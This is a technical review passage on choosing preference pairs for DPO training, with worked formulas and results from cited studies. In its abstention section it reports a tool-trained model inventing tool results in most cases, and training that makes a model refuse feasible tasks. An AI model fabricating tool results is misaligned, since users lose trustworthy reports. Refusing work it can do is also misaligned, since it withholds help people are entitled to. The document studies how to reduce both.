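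Differences this small are also hard to tell from chance, and the scores have no error bars or repeated runs. If a run's score varied between repeats with a standard deviation of half a point, four equally good datasets would differ by about 1 point from best to worst on average, which is nearly the spread observed here. The STEM scores have the same problem. An incorrect loser raised them by 0.5 points on average and a correct winner by 0.13. This would fit the idea that DPO mostly teaches a model what to avoid, but either effect could be noise.

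The experiment also left little room for correctness to matter, because Nemotron-8B already solved 91% of MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and the dataset was small. Weaker models have gained much more from correct-over-incorrect pairs. Llama-2-70B-Chat gained 17.5 points on GSM8K in its first round, and Qwen2-7B's MATH score rose from 52.2% to 58.2% when Xu and colleagues trained it on such pairs. But neither team tried the other three combinations, so their results don't show how much of those gains depended on correctness.

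Preferring correct answers is still the sensible default, because it did best on both measures and requires nothing extra once a verifier is in place. But the experiment is evidence against discarding every pair whose answers the verifier marks the same.

### Choosing pairs by the quality of the reasoning

Lee and colleagues also trained on pairs of answers from two models of very different ability, always preferring the 32-billion-parameter s1 model's answer to the 3-billion-parameter model's, regardless of the final answers. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each answer's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities: whether it used the facts of the problem, whether the plan made sense, whether each step followed from the last, whether the calculations were right, and how little padding it contained. They averaged five ratings for each quality.

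They then kept only the pairs with the largest gap on one quality. Training on all 16,500 pairs gave a score of 60% on hard mathematics problems, and training on the top 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that, whichever quality they used. Even training on 1,000 pairs improved on the untrained model by up to 2.3 points. Selecting pairs by the gap in whether each step followed from the last worked most consistently.

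This is good evidence for using smaller datasets but weaker evidence for this way of choosing them. The comparison was with the full set, not with 5,000 pairs picked at random, which might have done nearly as well if adding more pairs had already stopped improving results. The qualities are also hard to separate. The 1,000 pairs with the largest gap in overall plan and the 1,000 with the largest gap in step-by-step logic shared 87% of their pairs.

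### Right answers from bad reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer can't show whether the reasoning was sound. The problem is worst when there are few possible answers. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so 30 samples would contain seven or eight correct answers on average. The prompt would look moderately difficult, even though the model had no basis for its answers. Pang and colleagues still saw gains on ARC under these conditions, perhaps because the model could reason about most of the questions. The verdicts in *Q-Reflector* are yes or no, so a guess is right half the time, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

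In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep correctness first but choose within each group by how much the reasoning helped. Their model operates phone apps. At each step, it summarises the screen, plans a subtask, decides on an action and writes the command. They trained reward models to estimate the probability of the correct command before and after each of the first three stages. A stage's information gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one.

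Suppose the probability starts at 0.2, rises to 0.4 after the summary, falls to 0.3 after the plan and rises to 0.9 after the decision. The gains are

summary: log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69

plan: log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29

decision: log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10

The total is log(0.9/0.2), or 1.50. It depends only on the first and last probabilities, so it does not show the bad plan. The procedure therefore also checks whether every stage had a positive gain, and this attempt fails that check.

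They sampled ten attempts per step and chose the pair according to how many were correct:

- **Some correct:** the winner is the correct attempt with the highest product of total gain and accuracy, preferably one in which every stage helped. The loser is the incorrect attempt with the lowest total gain.
- **All correct:** the winner is again the attempt with the highest product, and every stage must have helped. The loser is the attempt with the lowest total gain among those in which at least one stage did not help.
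- **All wrong:** the labelled solution is the winner, and the attempt with the lowest total gain is the loser.

Accuracy here can be partial. A tap scores higher the closer it lands to the right place, and typed text is scored by its overlap with the correct text. On AITZ, a test of phone tasks, this partial credit gave 66.98% correct actions, compared with 65.51% when every action counted as simply right or wrong. However, multiplying accuracy by gain can rank a less accurate attempt higher if no correct attempt passes the stage check and the total gains are negative. For example, a gain of −0.5 gives a product of −0.5 at full accuracy but −0.2 at an accuracy of 0.4.

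Considering the reasoning seems to have helped. DPO with a rule-based reward that ignored the intermediate stages raised the share of correct actions from 62.25% to 65.37% on AITZ and from 67.28% to 70.20% on a second test, AMEX. Choosing by information gain raised it to 66.98% on AITZ and 72.61% on AMEX. The method needs a known correct action and reasoning with clear stages, so it would need some adapting for free-form answers.

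The opposite problem occurs when a wrong answer contains mostly good reasoning, since DPO treats the whole response as the loser. Xu and colleagues found that about 75% of Qwen2-7B's mathematical errors were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term. To target these, they had the model introduce an error into a correct step by changing a few tokens, then paired the original step with the altered one. Both versions follow the same earlier steps, so they differ in little besides the error. Training on these pairs alone raised Qwen2-7B's MATH score to 58.1%, about as much as training on pairs of complete correct and incorrect solutions. Training on both kinds of pairs raised it to 59.9%.

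*Every FLOP Counts* describes a related fix for formatting errors. In a separate DPO phase, the Ling team computed the loss only on the formatting, so that training would not penalise valid reasoning in the rejected answers.

### When every candidate is correct

As a model improves, more of its prompts have only correct answers. Li and colleagues sampled 12 solutions to each of 8,556 problems from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about 87% of the solutions were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, about 19% would have had 12 correct solutions. Difficulty varied, so the true share was probably higher.

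Pang and colleagues skip such prompts, which is reasonable if the model has little left to learn from them. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, however, correct-over-correct pairs improved the mathematics score, which is some reason to use these prompts. The developer then needs a criterion other than correctness to choose the winner.

When all the answers to a prompt are correct, one option is to prefer the one with sounder reasoning, as *CoME* does. The evidence that these all-correct pairs help is mixed. Adding them to pairs from prompts with both correct and wrong answers raised the share of correct actions from 65.93% to 66.98% on AITZ and from 72.15% to 72.61% on AMEX. When the training data also included pairs from prompts with only wrong answers, adding the all-correct pairs raised the AITZ result by 1.9 points but lowered the AMEX result by 1.1.

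Without staged reasoning, a judge can compare two correct solutions directly. Li and colleagues had a large model compare pairs of solutions for correctness, logic, clarity and efficiency, and allowed it to call both equally good or equally bad. They collected eight judgments per pair and kept the 85% of pairs on which at least five agreed. They used these judgments to teach models to compare reasoning, not for DPO, but a developer could use the same procedure to pick a winner among correct answers and drop pairs that are equally good.

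Another option is to prefer the shorter solution. The DPO dataset that Li and colleagues built as a baseline contained 70,352 pairs, some correct-over-incorrect and some short-over-long. Only about 13,600 of the sampled solutions were wrong, so the dataset must have reused wrong solutions several times or consisted largely of short-over-long pairs. For a 4-billion-parameter model, adding this DPO stage before reinforcement learning lowered average mathematics accuracy from 54.2% to 50.5%. For a 32-billion-parameter model with no reinforcement learning, DPO raised accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3%. Because the dataset mixes the two kinds of pair, and a much larger model wrote the solutions, these results don't isolate the effect of preferring short answers.

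When all the answers to a prompt are correct, pairs that prefer the shorter one carry a risk, because such prompts are mostly easy. A model that learns from them to skip steps may also do so on harder problems, where it needs those steps. The Ling team found that plain DPO did better than a version that controls for length, particularly on mathematics and coding. A developer who wants shorter answers could limit the number of these pairs in the dataset and check accuracy on hard problems separately.

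When sampling hasn't produced a loser, a developer can also make one by introducing errors into a correct solution. Xu and colleagues did this only for mixed prompts, but the method needs just one correct solution, so it should also work for all-correct prompts. The developer then knows which answer is correct and doesn't need length or a judge's opinion to choose the winner. Because the two answers will be nearly identical, it is more important to keep the winner's probability from falling, for example with the likelihood term.

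## What can be learned when no candidate is correct?

If every candidate for a prompt is wrong, the verifier gives them all the same label, so a rule that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones produces no pairs. This is common on hard data. In *Distill Where You Fail*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and all eight were wrong on about 9,000 of 57,000 mathematics problems. The model has the most to learn from such problems, but a pair built from them can also easily teach it something false.

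### Dropping the prompt or sampling more

The simplest choice is to drop the prompt, as Pang and colleagues did. This costs little if the problem is far beyond the model, but eight failures don't prove that it is. The chance that every candidate fails depends on how often the model solves the problem:

| Success rate | 8 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
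| 5% | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 53% |

Extra samples produce a correct answer for most prompts with a 5% success rate but for only about half of those with a 1% rate. The first correct answer takes 20 samples on average at 5% and 100 at 1%, so it makes sense to sample in stages, drawing more only for the prompts that failed the first time. If most of the failed candidates agree on one answer, the developer should check the answer key before drawing more samples.

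The pairs gained this way are not always good ones, as Xu and colleagues found when extra sampling made their models worse.

### Ranking the wrong answers

Some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so a judge could still pick a winner. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested whether judges can do this and whether training on the resulting pairs helps. Their full study covered seven models and eight datasets, but the main experiments used four tasks where a program or model could measure how wrong an answer was:

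- **Knowledge Crosswords:** the model fills three blanks with names that fit a set of facts. The measure is the share of blanks it fills correctly.
- **Shortest path:** the model finds the shortest route through a network. The measure falls from 1 for the shortest route to 0 for the longest.
- **Biographies:** the measure is the share of stated facts that Wikipedia passages support.
- **Commonsense questions:** a separate model rates how plausible the chosen option is.

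If the shortest route has length 5 and the longest has length 15, a route of length 8 scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and a route of length 11 scores 0.4. The route of length 8 is less wrong, so it should be the preferred answer in the pair.

They sampled ten answers per question from each of three models, discarded the correct ones, and compared several ways of ranking the rest without access to the right answer. Preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o's direct comparisons agreed with the measure 56.2% of the time, or 62.4% after they removed verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. The best method had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps, which raised agreement to 70.9%. Without the filter, agreement was much lower because GPT-4o often gave two wrong answers the same score.

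Even the best method reverses about three pairs in ten. On answers from Llama-3-8B, it was right 79% of the time for Knowledge Crosswords and biographies but only 53% for commonsense questions. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-4o ranked wrong answers from the other two models with about 70% accuracy, but its own with only 52%. Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, reached 65% on the same GPT-4o answers, so it was possible to rank them more accurately. This is a reason for developers who sample candidates from the model in training not to use that model as the judge.

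For the training test, Yao and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3-8B with 4,000 pairs per dataset. The table shows the share of correct answers when the pairs came from all three models:

| Training pairs | Crosswords | Biographies | Commonsense | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 2.7% | 66.9% | 14.2% |
| Wrong over wrong, GPT-4o's largest gaps | 56.5% | 12.9% | 67.7% | 30.3% |
| Wrong over wrong, labels from the measure | 58.1% | 8.6% | 69.7% | 22.6% |
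| Correct over wrong | 78.7% | n/a | 71.1% | 26.8% |

Training only on wrong answers more than doubled accuracy on shortest-path problems but barely changed it on Crosswords. Using the pairs that GPT-4o scored furthest apart gave an average gain of 7.0 points. The gain was still 6.0 points when all the answers came from Llama-3-8B itself, so the improvement didn't depend on copying stronger models. The answers that stayed wrong also became less wrong, and the model's confidence came closer to its accuracy. But most test sets had only about 60 questions, so a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of improvement.

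On the three tasks where both were tested, correct-over-wrong pairs added 13.3 points on average, against 6.0 for GPT-4o's wrong-over-wrong pairs. Wrong-over-wrong pairs are therefore a fallback for prompts that have no correct answer, and a poor replacement for correct-over-wrong pairs when a prompt has both correct and wrong answers.

Perfectly labelled pairs did no better than GPT-4o's, and across all the runs Yao and colleagues found no significant link between label accuracy and the gain in correct answers. One explanation is that only GPT-4o's set was limited to pairs with a large gap between the answers. Another is that part of the gain did not depend on which answer was preferred, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where training helped even when incorrect answers were ranked above correct ones. A run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped would help to separate these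 explanations, but the four kinds of pair in the main comparison did not include this control.

The experiment also differs from real all-wrong prompts because Yao and colleagues created the all-wrong condition by discarding correct answers, so the model could already solve many of the questions. A model probably makes better mistakes, and learns more from them, on problems it partly understands.

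### Relying on the difference alone

Delta learning builds pairs without a judge by taking the winner from one model and the loser from a weaker one. The hypothesis is that the difference between the two responses can improve a model even if that model could write a better response than either. Geng and colleagues supported this with the heading-count experiment and the Qwen pairs described earlier. When they swapped the heading pairs as a control, so that two headings were preferred to three, the average count fell to 1.1 instead of rising.

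In a more realistic test with 50,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so the winners were no better than what the model already wrote. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Swapping the winners and losers instead lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the order of the pair clearly mattered in this test.

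The preferred responses can also come from a model considerably weaker than the one being trained. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT, yet preferring its responses to those of the 0.5-billion-parameter version raised Tülu's average from 57.2 to 59.3. For pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, always preferring the larger model's response worked about as well as using GPT-4o's judgements. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and training gave an average of 63.4 with the size-based labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's.

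Geng and colleagues also give a proof for a simple classifier. The student, the two teachers and the true rule are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a model is more accurate the smaller its angle to the true rule. Training on the better teacher's labels over the worse one's moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. Let α be the cosine of a model's angle to the true rule, with α₀ for the student and α_w and α_l for the better and worse teachers. Training helps if

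(α_w − α_l) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

where s measures how far the teachers' difference lines up with the student's existing errors. Take a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.10. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so s is usually close to zero and the student improves, although both teachers are worse than it is.

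This proof doesn't cover pairs of wrong answers, however. The classifier has only two possible labels, so if both teachers are wrong about an example, they give the same label and the gradient for that pair is zero. All the learning comes from examples where one teacher is right and the other is wrong. The result carries over to long answers only if we treat each answer as many small decisions and the winner is right more often. That can be true of two failed solutions, though not of two identical wrong guesses on a multiple-choice question.

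The language-model experiments have a similar limit. They show that two weak datasets can help, but a weak model's responses are often correct, so the experiments don't show that two wrong answers to the same question can help.

Later work has mostly used the idea with stronger winners. In *Olmo 3*, the developers took completions that no longer helped as fine-tuning data for their reasoning models and paired them with worse ones. But many of the winners came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which is not weak compared with a 7-billion-parameter student. In a closer test, Lee and colleagues built pairs from reasoning problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model's solution as the winner and a 3-billion-parameter model's as the loser. The model trained on these pairs did about as well as one trained to prefer verified correct solutions over incorrect ones from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

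When every answer to a prompt is wrong, a developer could still build a preference pair by using the model's own failed answer as the winner and a smaller model's answer as the loser. The developer should first use a verifier to confirm that the smaller model's answer is also wrong, because small models sometimes succeed where larger ones fail.

### Does a wrong winner become more likely?

Training on these pairs could hurt the model, because DPO raises the probability of one wrong answer relative to another. Whether it does depends on what happens to the probability of correct answers, which are not in the pairs.

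Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 75% of the time, another wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct answer 5% of the time. Suppose too that training can adjust a separate score for each answer, and that the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. A pair of wrong answers then raises the winner's score by some amount t, lowers the loser's by t, and leaves the correct answer's score alone. The correct answer's new probability is

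0.05 / (0.05 + P_w · e^t + P_l · e^(−t))

where P_w and P_l are the starting probabilities of the winner and loser. If the common wrong answer wins, the correct answer's probability falls from the start, reaching 2.3% at t = 1. If the rare wrong answer wins, the correct answer first gains, up to a peak of 6.1%. It is back at 5% once the two wrong answers have swapped probabilities, and then it keeps falling.

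That swap happens at t = 1.32. The implicit reward margin is 2βt, which is only 0.26 at that point when β = 0.1, and DPO training often produces much larger margins. The worry is justified in this simplified model, because the wrong winner eventually takes over in either case.

A real model uses the same parameters for every answer, so if two wrong answers differ because one contains an extra miscalculation, training against the miscalculation can also make it rarer in other answers and on other problems. Any lasting benefit has to come from this transfer. Multiple-choice questions allow less of it than open-ended ones, which is consistent with the small gains on Crosswords and commonsense questions.

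The experiments are more encouraging than the simplified model. Yao and colleagues' main results cover eight sets of wrong-over-wrong pairs on each of four tasks, and accuracy fell in only one of the 32 cases. Lee and colleagues' wrong-over-wrong pairs also raised accuracy slightly. Accuracy is an indirect test, since a particular wrong answer can become more common while overall accuracy improves. The benefit may also be limited to tasks close to the training task. On two related tasks outside the training data, Yao and colleagues' models gained only 0.2 points of accuracy on average.

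Training a model to imitate weak winners does much more harm than training it to prefer them to worse responses. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining winners lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

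The likelihood term that Pang and colleagues add to DPO trains the model to imitate the winner. This is useful when the winner is correct, but on an all-wrong prompt it directly trains the model to write a wrong answer, so a developer should switch the term off for these pairs. The simplified model gives a reason not to break ties between wrong answers by frequency. Choosing the more common answer as the winner, on the theory that agreement suggests correctness, reinforces the mistake that the model already makes most.

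### Teaching something other than correctness

If every answer is wrong, a pair can still teach tone, format or honesty. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) built such pairs from number puzzles that have no solution. They found that Google's Gemma 3 27B often wrote despairing replies after users repeatedly rejected its answers. A judge scored 35% of replies at 5 or more on a frustration scale from 0 to 10.

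To get calm replies, Soligo and colleagues added reassuring text to the prompts. They kept replies only from conversations that scored 0 or 1 at every turn, then removed the reassuring text. They paired each calm reply, as the preferred answer, with a reply that scored at least 3 on the same puzzle at the same point in a conversation. One pass of DPO over 280 such pairs cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The effect extended to other kinds of question and to longer conversations, and scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall.

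A few hundred pairs were enough because they all differed in the same way. This also makes it risky to rank wrong answers with a general-purpose judge. If the judge can't identify which solution is nearer to correct, it may consistently prefer the more confident or better formatted one, and DPO will teach the model that preference just as efficiently.

### Making a known solution the winner

Training datasets often include a worked solution, which can supply the missing correct answer. *CoME* uses the labelled solution as the winner only when every attempt fails, whereas Pang and colleagues added a human-written solution for every GSM8K problem. Using dataset solutions only for prompts with no correct attempt keeps most winners on-policy.

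The main difficulty with using a known solution as the winner is that the model may be very unlikely to write it. Suppose the solution has a log-probability of −300 under the reference policy, while the model's own answers are around −60. If training raises the solution to −280, it contributes 0.1 · 20 = 2 to the margin at β = 0.1. The DPO loss for the pair is then already low, although the solution is still far less probable than anything the model normally writes. The likelihood term is worth keeping here because it continues to raise the solution's probability after the DPO gradient has weakened.

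The known solution also differs from the model's failed attempts in length, layout and vocabulary, so the model can lower the DPO loss by learning those differences instead of the mathematics.

The nearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers per prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the group's average, so it learns nothing from an all-wrong prompt. Han and colleagues compared it with ReLIFT, a method that fine-tunes on known answers for those prompts:

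| Student model | Maths, GRPO | Maths, ReLIFT | Code, GRPO | Code, ReLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.6% | 52.5% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% | 65.1% | 71.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.4% | 27.2% | 51.9% | 62.1% |

Known answers helped two of the models a great deal on code and made little difference in mathematics, but they can also do harm. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LUFFY, which replaces one of the model's own samples with a DeepSeek-R1 solution. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 17.8% on average before training, 21.9% after GRPO and 14.7% with LUFFY. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did slightly better with LUFFY than with GRPO. Xia and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too unlike the smaller model's writing. LUFFY adds outside solutions to all prompts, so using them only after the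 model has failed should reduce this risk. However, the gap in ability between the two models is also widest on those prompts.

### Giving a hint, or borrowing from a teacher

With a hint, the model can write the correct solution in its own words. Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints for prompts where every answer was wrong. The second model receives the question, a failed attempt and a known solution, and writes four hints that must not reveal the answer. The main model then tries the problem eight times with each hint.

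A hint that does most of the work produces correct solutions that the model could never reach without it. Xia and colleagues measure this as hint reliance, written ρ, which is the log-probability of a correct solution with the hint minus its log-probability without it, averaged over the correct solutions. They prove that

success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint · e^(−ρ)

If the model succeeds 40% of the time with a hint and its reliance on the hint, ρ, is 2, its success rate without the hint is at least 5.4%. If ρ is 5, this lower bound drops to 0.3%. The bound describes the model before it learns from the solution, so a low-reliance hint is an efficient way to find solutions that the model could already have produced with enough sampling. HiLL favours low-reliance hints that lead to a mix of right and wrong attempts. In practice, it divides ρ by the solution's length,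 so the exact bound no longer applies.

For a geometry problem, HiLL's hint was to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and one of eight attempts succeeded. A version trained without the reliance penalty gave the coordinates and specified which equations to form, and three of eight succeeded. Although the hint from the version with the penalty helped less on this problem, training with the penalty led to higher average mathematics accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.1% with GRPO, 42.7% with hints but no penalty, and 44.2% with the penalty. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 21.9%, 23.7% and 24.6%. HiLL's training steps took 2.6 times as long as GRPO's for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama, which failed more often.

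HiLL leaves the hint in the prompt during training. For DPO, a developer could instead pair the hinted solution with an unhinted failure and remove the hint from the prompt, much as Soligo and colleagues removed their reassuring text. Their experiment shows that this can work for tone, but none of these studies tested it for mathematics. Hint reliance would be a sensible filter because it measures how unlikely the hinted solution becomes without the hint. The developer should also discard solutions that mention the hint.

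A stronger model can also supply solutions. Han and colleagues had a teacher model guide the student's word choices, and got better results using only the roughly 2,000 problems that the student always failed and the teacher always solved than using all 57,000. Their full method applies this guidance only to prompts where all the student's answers are wrong, and gives more weight to those the teacher solves reliably. It also fine-tunes the student on the teacher's shortest correct solution. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding this fine-tuning raised average mathematics accuracy from 53.2% to 55.4%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO alone.

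These are reinforcement-learning results too, but the selection rules can be applied unchanged to preference pairs. A developer could sample the teacher several times on each problem, keep only the problems that it solves consistently, and use its shortest correct solution as the winner. If the teacher solves a problem only once in eight attempts, that solution is more likely to be a lucky answer with bad reasoning.

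### Preferring an honest "I cannot answer"

Sometimes the best response is to admit failure. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use software tools through reinforcement learning. They gave it requests that needed a particular tool, but provided either no tools or only an irrelevant one. The model invented or misused a tool in 90.2% of cases with no tools and in all cases with an irrelevant tool. Telling it in the prompt not to use tools it didn't have made almost no difference.

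They then trained the model on two kinds of pair. When the tool was missing, the preferred answer admitted this and the rejected answer invented a result. When the tool was available, the preferred answer used it correctly and the rejected answer was a refusal. The second kind is essential because without it, refusals would be preferred in every pair that included one, and the model could learn to refuse everything.

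| | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| After DPO as well | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The first two columns show how often the model made up or misused a tool. It did so much less often after DPO, but it lost about a quarter of its reward on tasks it could do, despite the pairs that discouraged refusing.

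The harm could be greater for all-wrong prompts in mathematics. Yin and colleagues knew that their requests were impossible, whereas a run of failures shows only that a problem is hard. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will still fail all eight attempts in 17% of cases. Rewarding it for saying that it can't answer would teach it to give up on something it can sometimes do. Abstention is better suited to questions that lack necessary information, that need a tool the model doesn't have, or where a wrong answer is much worse than none.

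### Pushing every wrong answer down

When both answers in a pair are wrong, DPO can't be relied on to make both less likely, because lowering their log-probabilities by the same amount leaves its loss unchanged.

Reinforcement learning can do it. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. Let p be the model's chance of a correct answer and q = 1 − p its chance of a wrong one. The average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's wrong answers is

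(1/q) · Σ ∇π(y) = ∇q/q = ∇ log q

where the sum runs over all wrong answers. Stepping against this gradient lowers q and so raises p, although the model has seen no correct answer.

The expected push toward correct answers is (p/q) · ∇ log p, where p is the model's success rate and q = 1 − p. The push is weak when success is rare, because p/q is about 0.05 at a 5% success rate and 0.001 at 0.1%. If the model never succeeds, the expected push is zero, and lowering the probability of the sampled answers only raises the probability of other wrong ones.

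Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with four samples per problem. Their method reached 73.8% accuracy, averaged over seven runs, while a version of GRPO reached 28.4% and the untrained model 25.5%. With eight samples per problem, which leave fewer groups without a correct answer, the gap between the two methods was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%.

Those figures probably overstate how much the model learned about mathematics. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, so many of the "wrong" answers may have been unfinished or in the wrong format. In a second test, on 200 problems of the same kind with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, the untrained model got 81.4% right, compared with 85.3% for GRPO and 93.2% for their method. The method also learns from groups in which every answer is correct, so its advantage doesn't come only from all-wrong prompts.

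The method did not improve a 2-billion-parameter model that started at 17.4%, as the theory would predict if the model almost never solved most problems. On MATH-500, with eight samples, the method scored 29.3%, below GRPO's 32.3%.

When every candidate is wrong, the most DPO can do is use them as rejected answers and pair them with a better chosen answer from elsewhere, such as a known solution or one generated with a hint.

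### What to do with D, E and F

When every candidate is wrong, the right first step is to sample more. If the first three samples in the running example had been D, E and F, which the judge scored 8, 5 and 3, all would have been wrong, but the next three would have been the correct answers A, B and C. Half of the six candidates were correct, and a model with a 50% success rate fails three times in a row one time in eight.

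If a few dozen more samples also fail and a known solution exists, the developer can use that solution as the winner and D as the loser. D is a more useful loser than F because the judge missed its mistake, whereas F scored only 3 and is probably wrong in an obvious way. If the model can solve the problem with a hint, its solution would be a better winner than the known one because it would be closer to the model's own writing. Using an honest refusal as the winner would teach the model to decline a question that has an answer.

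Without any correct solution, the judge's scores suggest preferring D to F, with a gap of 5. Training on that pair helps if D got further into the problem than F, but does harm if D is merely more fluent. The pair is worth using only if the judge can accurately rank wrong answers on similar problems where the developer can measure partial progress, for example by counting correct steps. If the judge's accuracy on those problems is close to 50%, dropping the prompt is safer.

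## What does ranking every response gain, and what does it cost?

Most of the rules so far take one or two pairs from each prompt and leave the other candidates unused. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) notes that a single pair omits how strong the preference is, whether two responses are about equally good, and which other responses to the prompt were also good. A full ranking recovers some of this information but requires more judging, more training or both, depending on how the developer obtains the ranking and uses it in the loss.

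### Judge calls and training pairs

Pointwise scoring of n candidates takes n judge calls, as does comparing each candidate with one outside reference answer. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls.

| Candidates | Pointwise scores | Every pair | Every pair, in both orders | Each against a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 16 |

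Sorting needs fewer comparisons. Merge sort orders 4, 8 or 16 candidates with at most 5, 17 or 49 comparisons. But it relies on the judge being consistent, and one wrong verdict can misplace several candidates.

The number of training pairs is a separate choice. Sixteen pointwise scores can rank 16 candidates. Without further judging, the developer can then take one pair from that ranking, 15 pairs with the best candidate as the chosen response, or all 120 pairs.

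The extra pairs can still take a lot of compute to train on. Ordinary DPO code runs the model on both responses in every pair, so 120 pairs take 240 passes even though there are only 16 different responses. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss called GraphDPO, whose computation grows linearly with the number of responses rather than quadratically. Most of the saving over separate pairs comes from computing each response's log-probability once and reusing it, which an all-pairs loss can do too. The remaining arithmetic is trivial. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a much more complicated loss on groups of eight responses, and it added less than 0.1% to the training time of the paper's coding experiments. However, reusing log-probabilities requires all of a prompt's candidates to be in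 the same update, which makes batches larger.

### Three losses for one ranking

Let s be a response's implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and number the candidates from best to worst. The simplest way to use the ranking is to add up the DPO losses of all the pairs. A listwise loss instead treats the ranking as a single observation. It usually relies on the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeated choice: pick the best of all n candidates, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^s. The loss is the negative log-probability of the whole ranking:

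loss = −Σ log( e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_(i+1)) + … + e^(s_n)) )

The sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1, since the last choice is forced. With two candidates there is only one term:

−log( e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2)) ) = −log σ(s_1 − s_2)

This is the DPO loss, because s_1 − s_2 is the implicit reward margin. With three candidates there are two terms:

loss = −log( e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3)) ) − log( e^(s_2) / (e^(s_2) + e^(s_3)) )

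At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the ranking has probability 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 and the loss is log 6, or about 1.79. If training moves the rewards to 2, 1 and 0, the probability rises to 0.67 · 0.73 = 0.49 and the loss falls to 0.72.

Keeping only the first term gives the third option, in which the best candidate competes against all the others and their order doesn't matter. The table shows how hard each loss pushes each response's log-probability up or down, leaving out the common factor β:

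| Loss | Best, at start | Middle | Worst | Best, at rewards 2, 1, 0 | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Listwise | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Best against the rest | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.33 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

The losses differ most in how they treat the middle response. The listwise loss raises it slightly, while the best-against-the-rest loss lowers it, and does so more strongly relative to the worst response as training goes on. Lowering it helps if the middle response is a convincing mistake, but hurts if it is nearly as good as the winner. This would happen with A and B in the six-candidate example, where B would count as a loser only because A was drawn as the winner.

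The listwise loss also puts heavy emphasis on the bottom of a long list. With 16 candidates, it initially raises the top ten, the best by 0.94 and the tenth by 0.07, and lowers the worst by 2.38. This emphasis could be a drawback for large n, because Xiao and colleagues found that the worst of several hundred candidates works poorly as the rejected response in a pair. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes LiPO, which keeps separate pairs but weights each by its contribution to a ranking metric. Such metrics usually give the most weight to mistakes near the top of the list.

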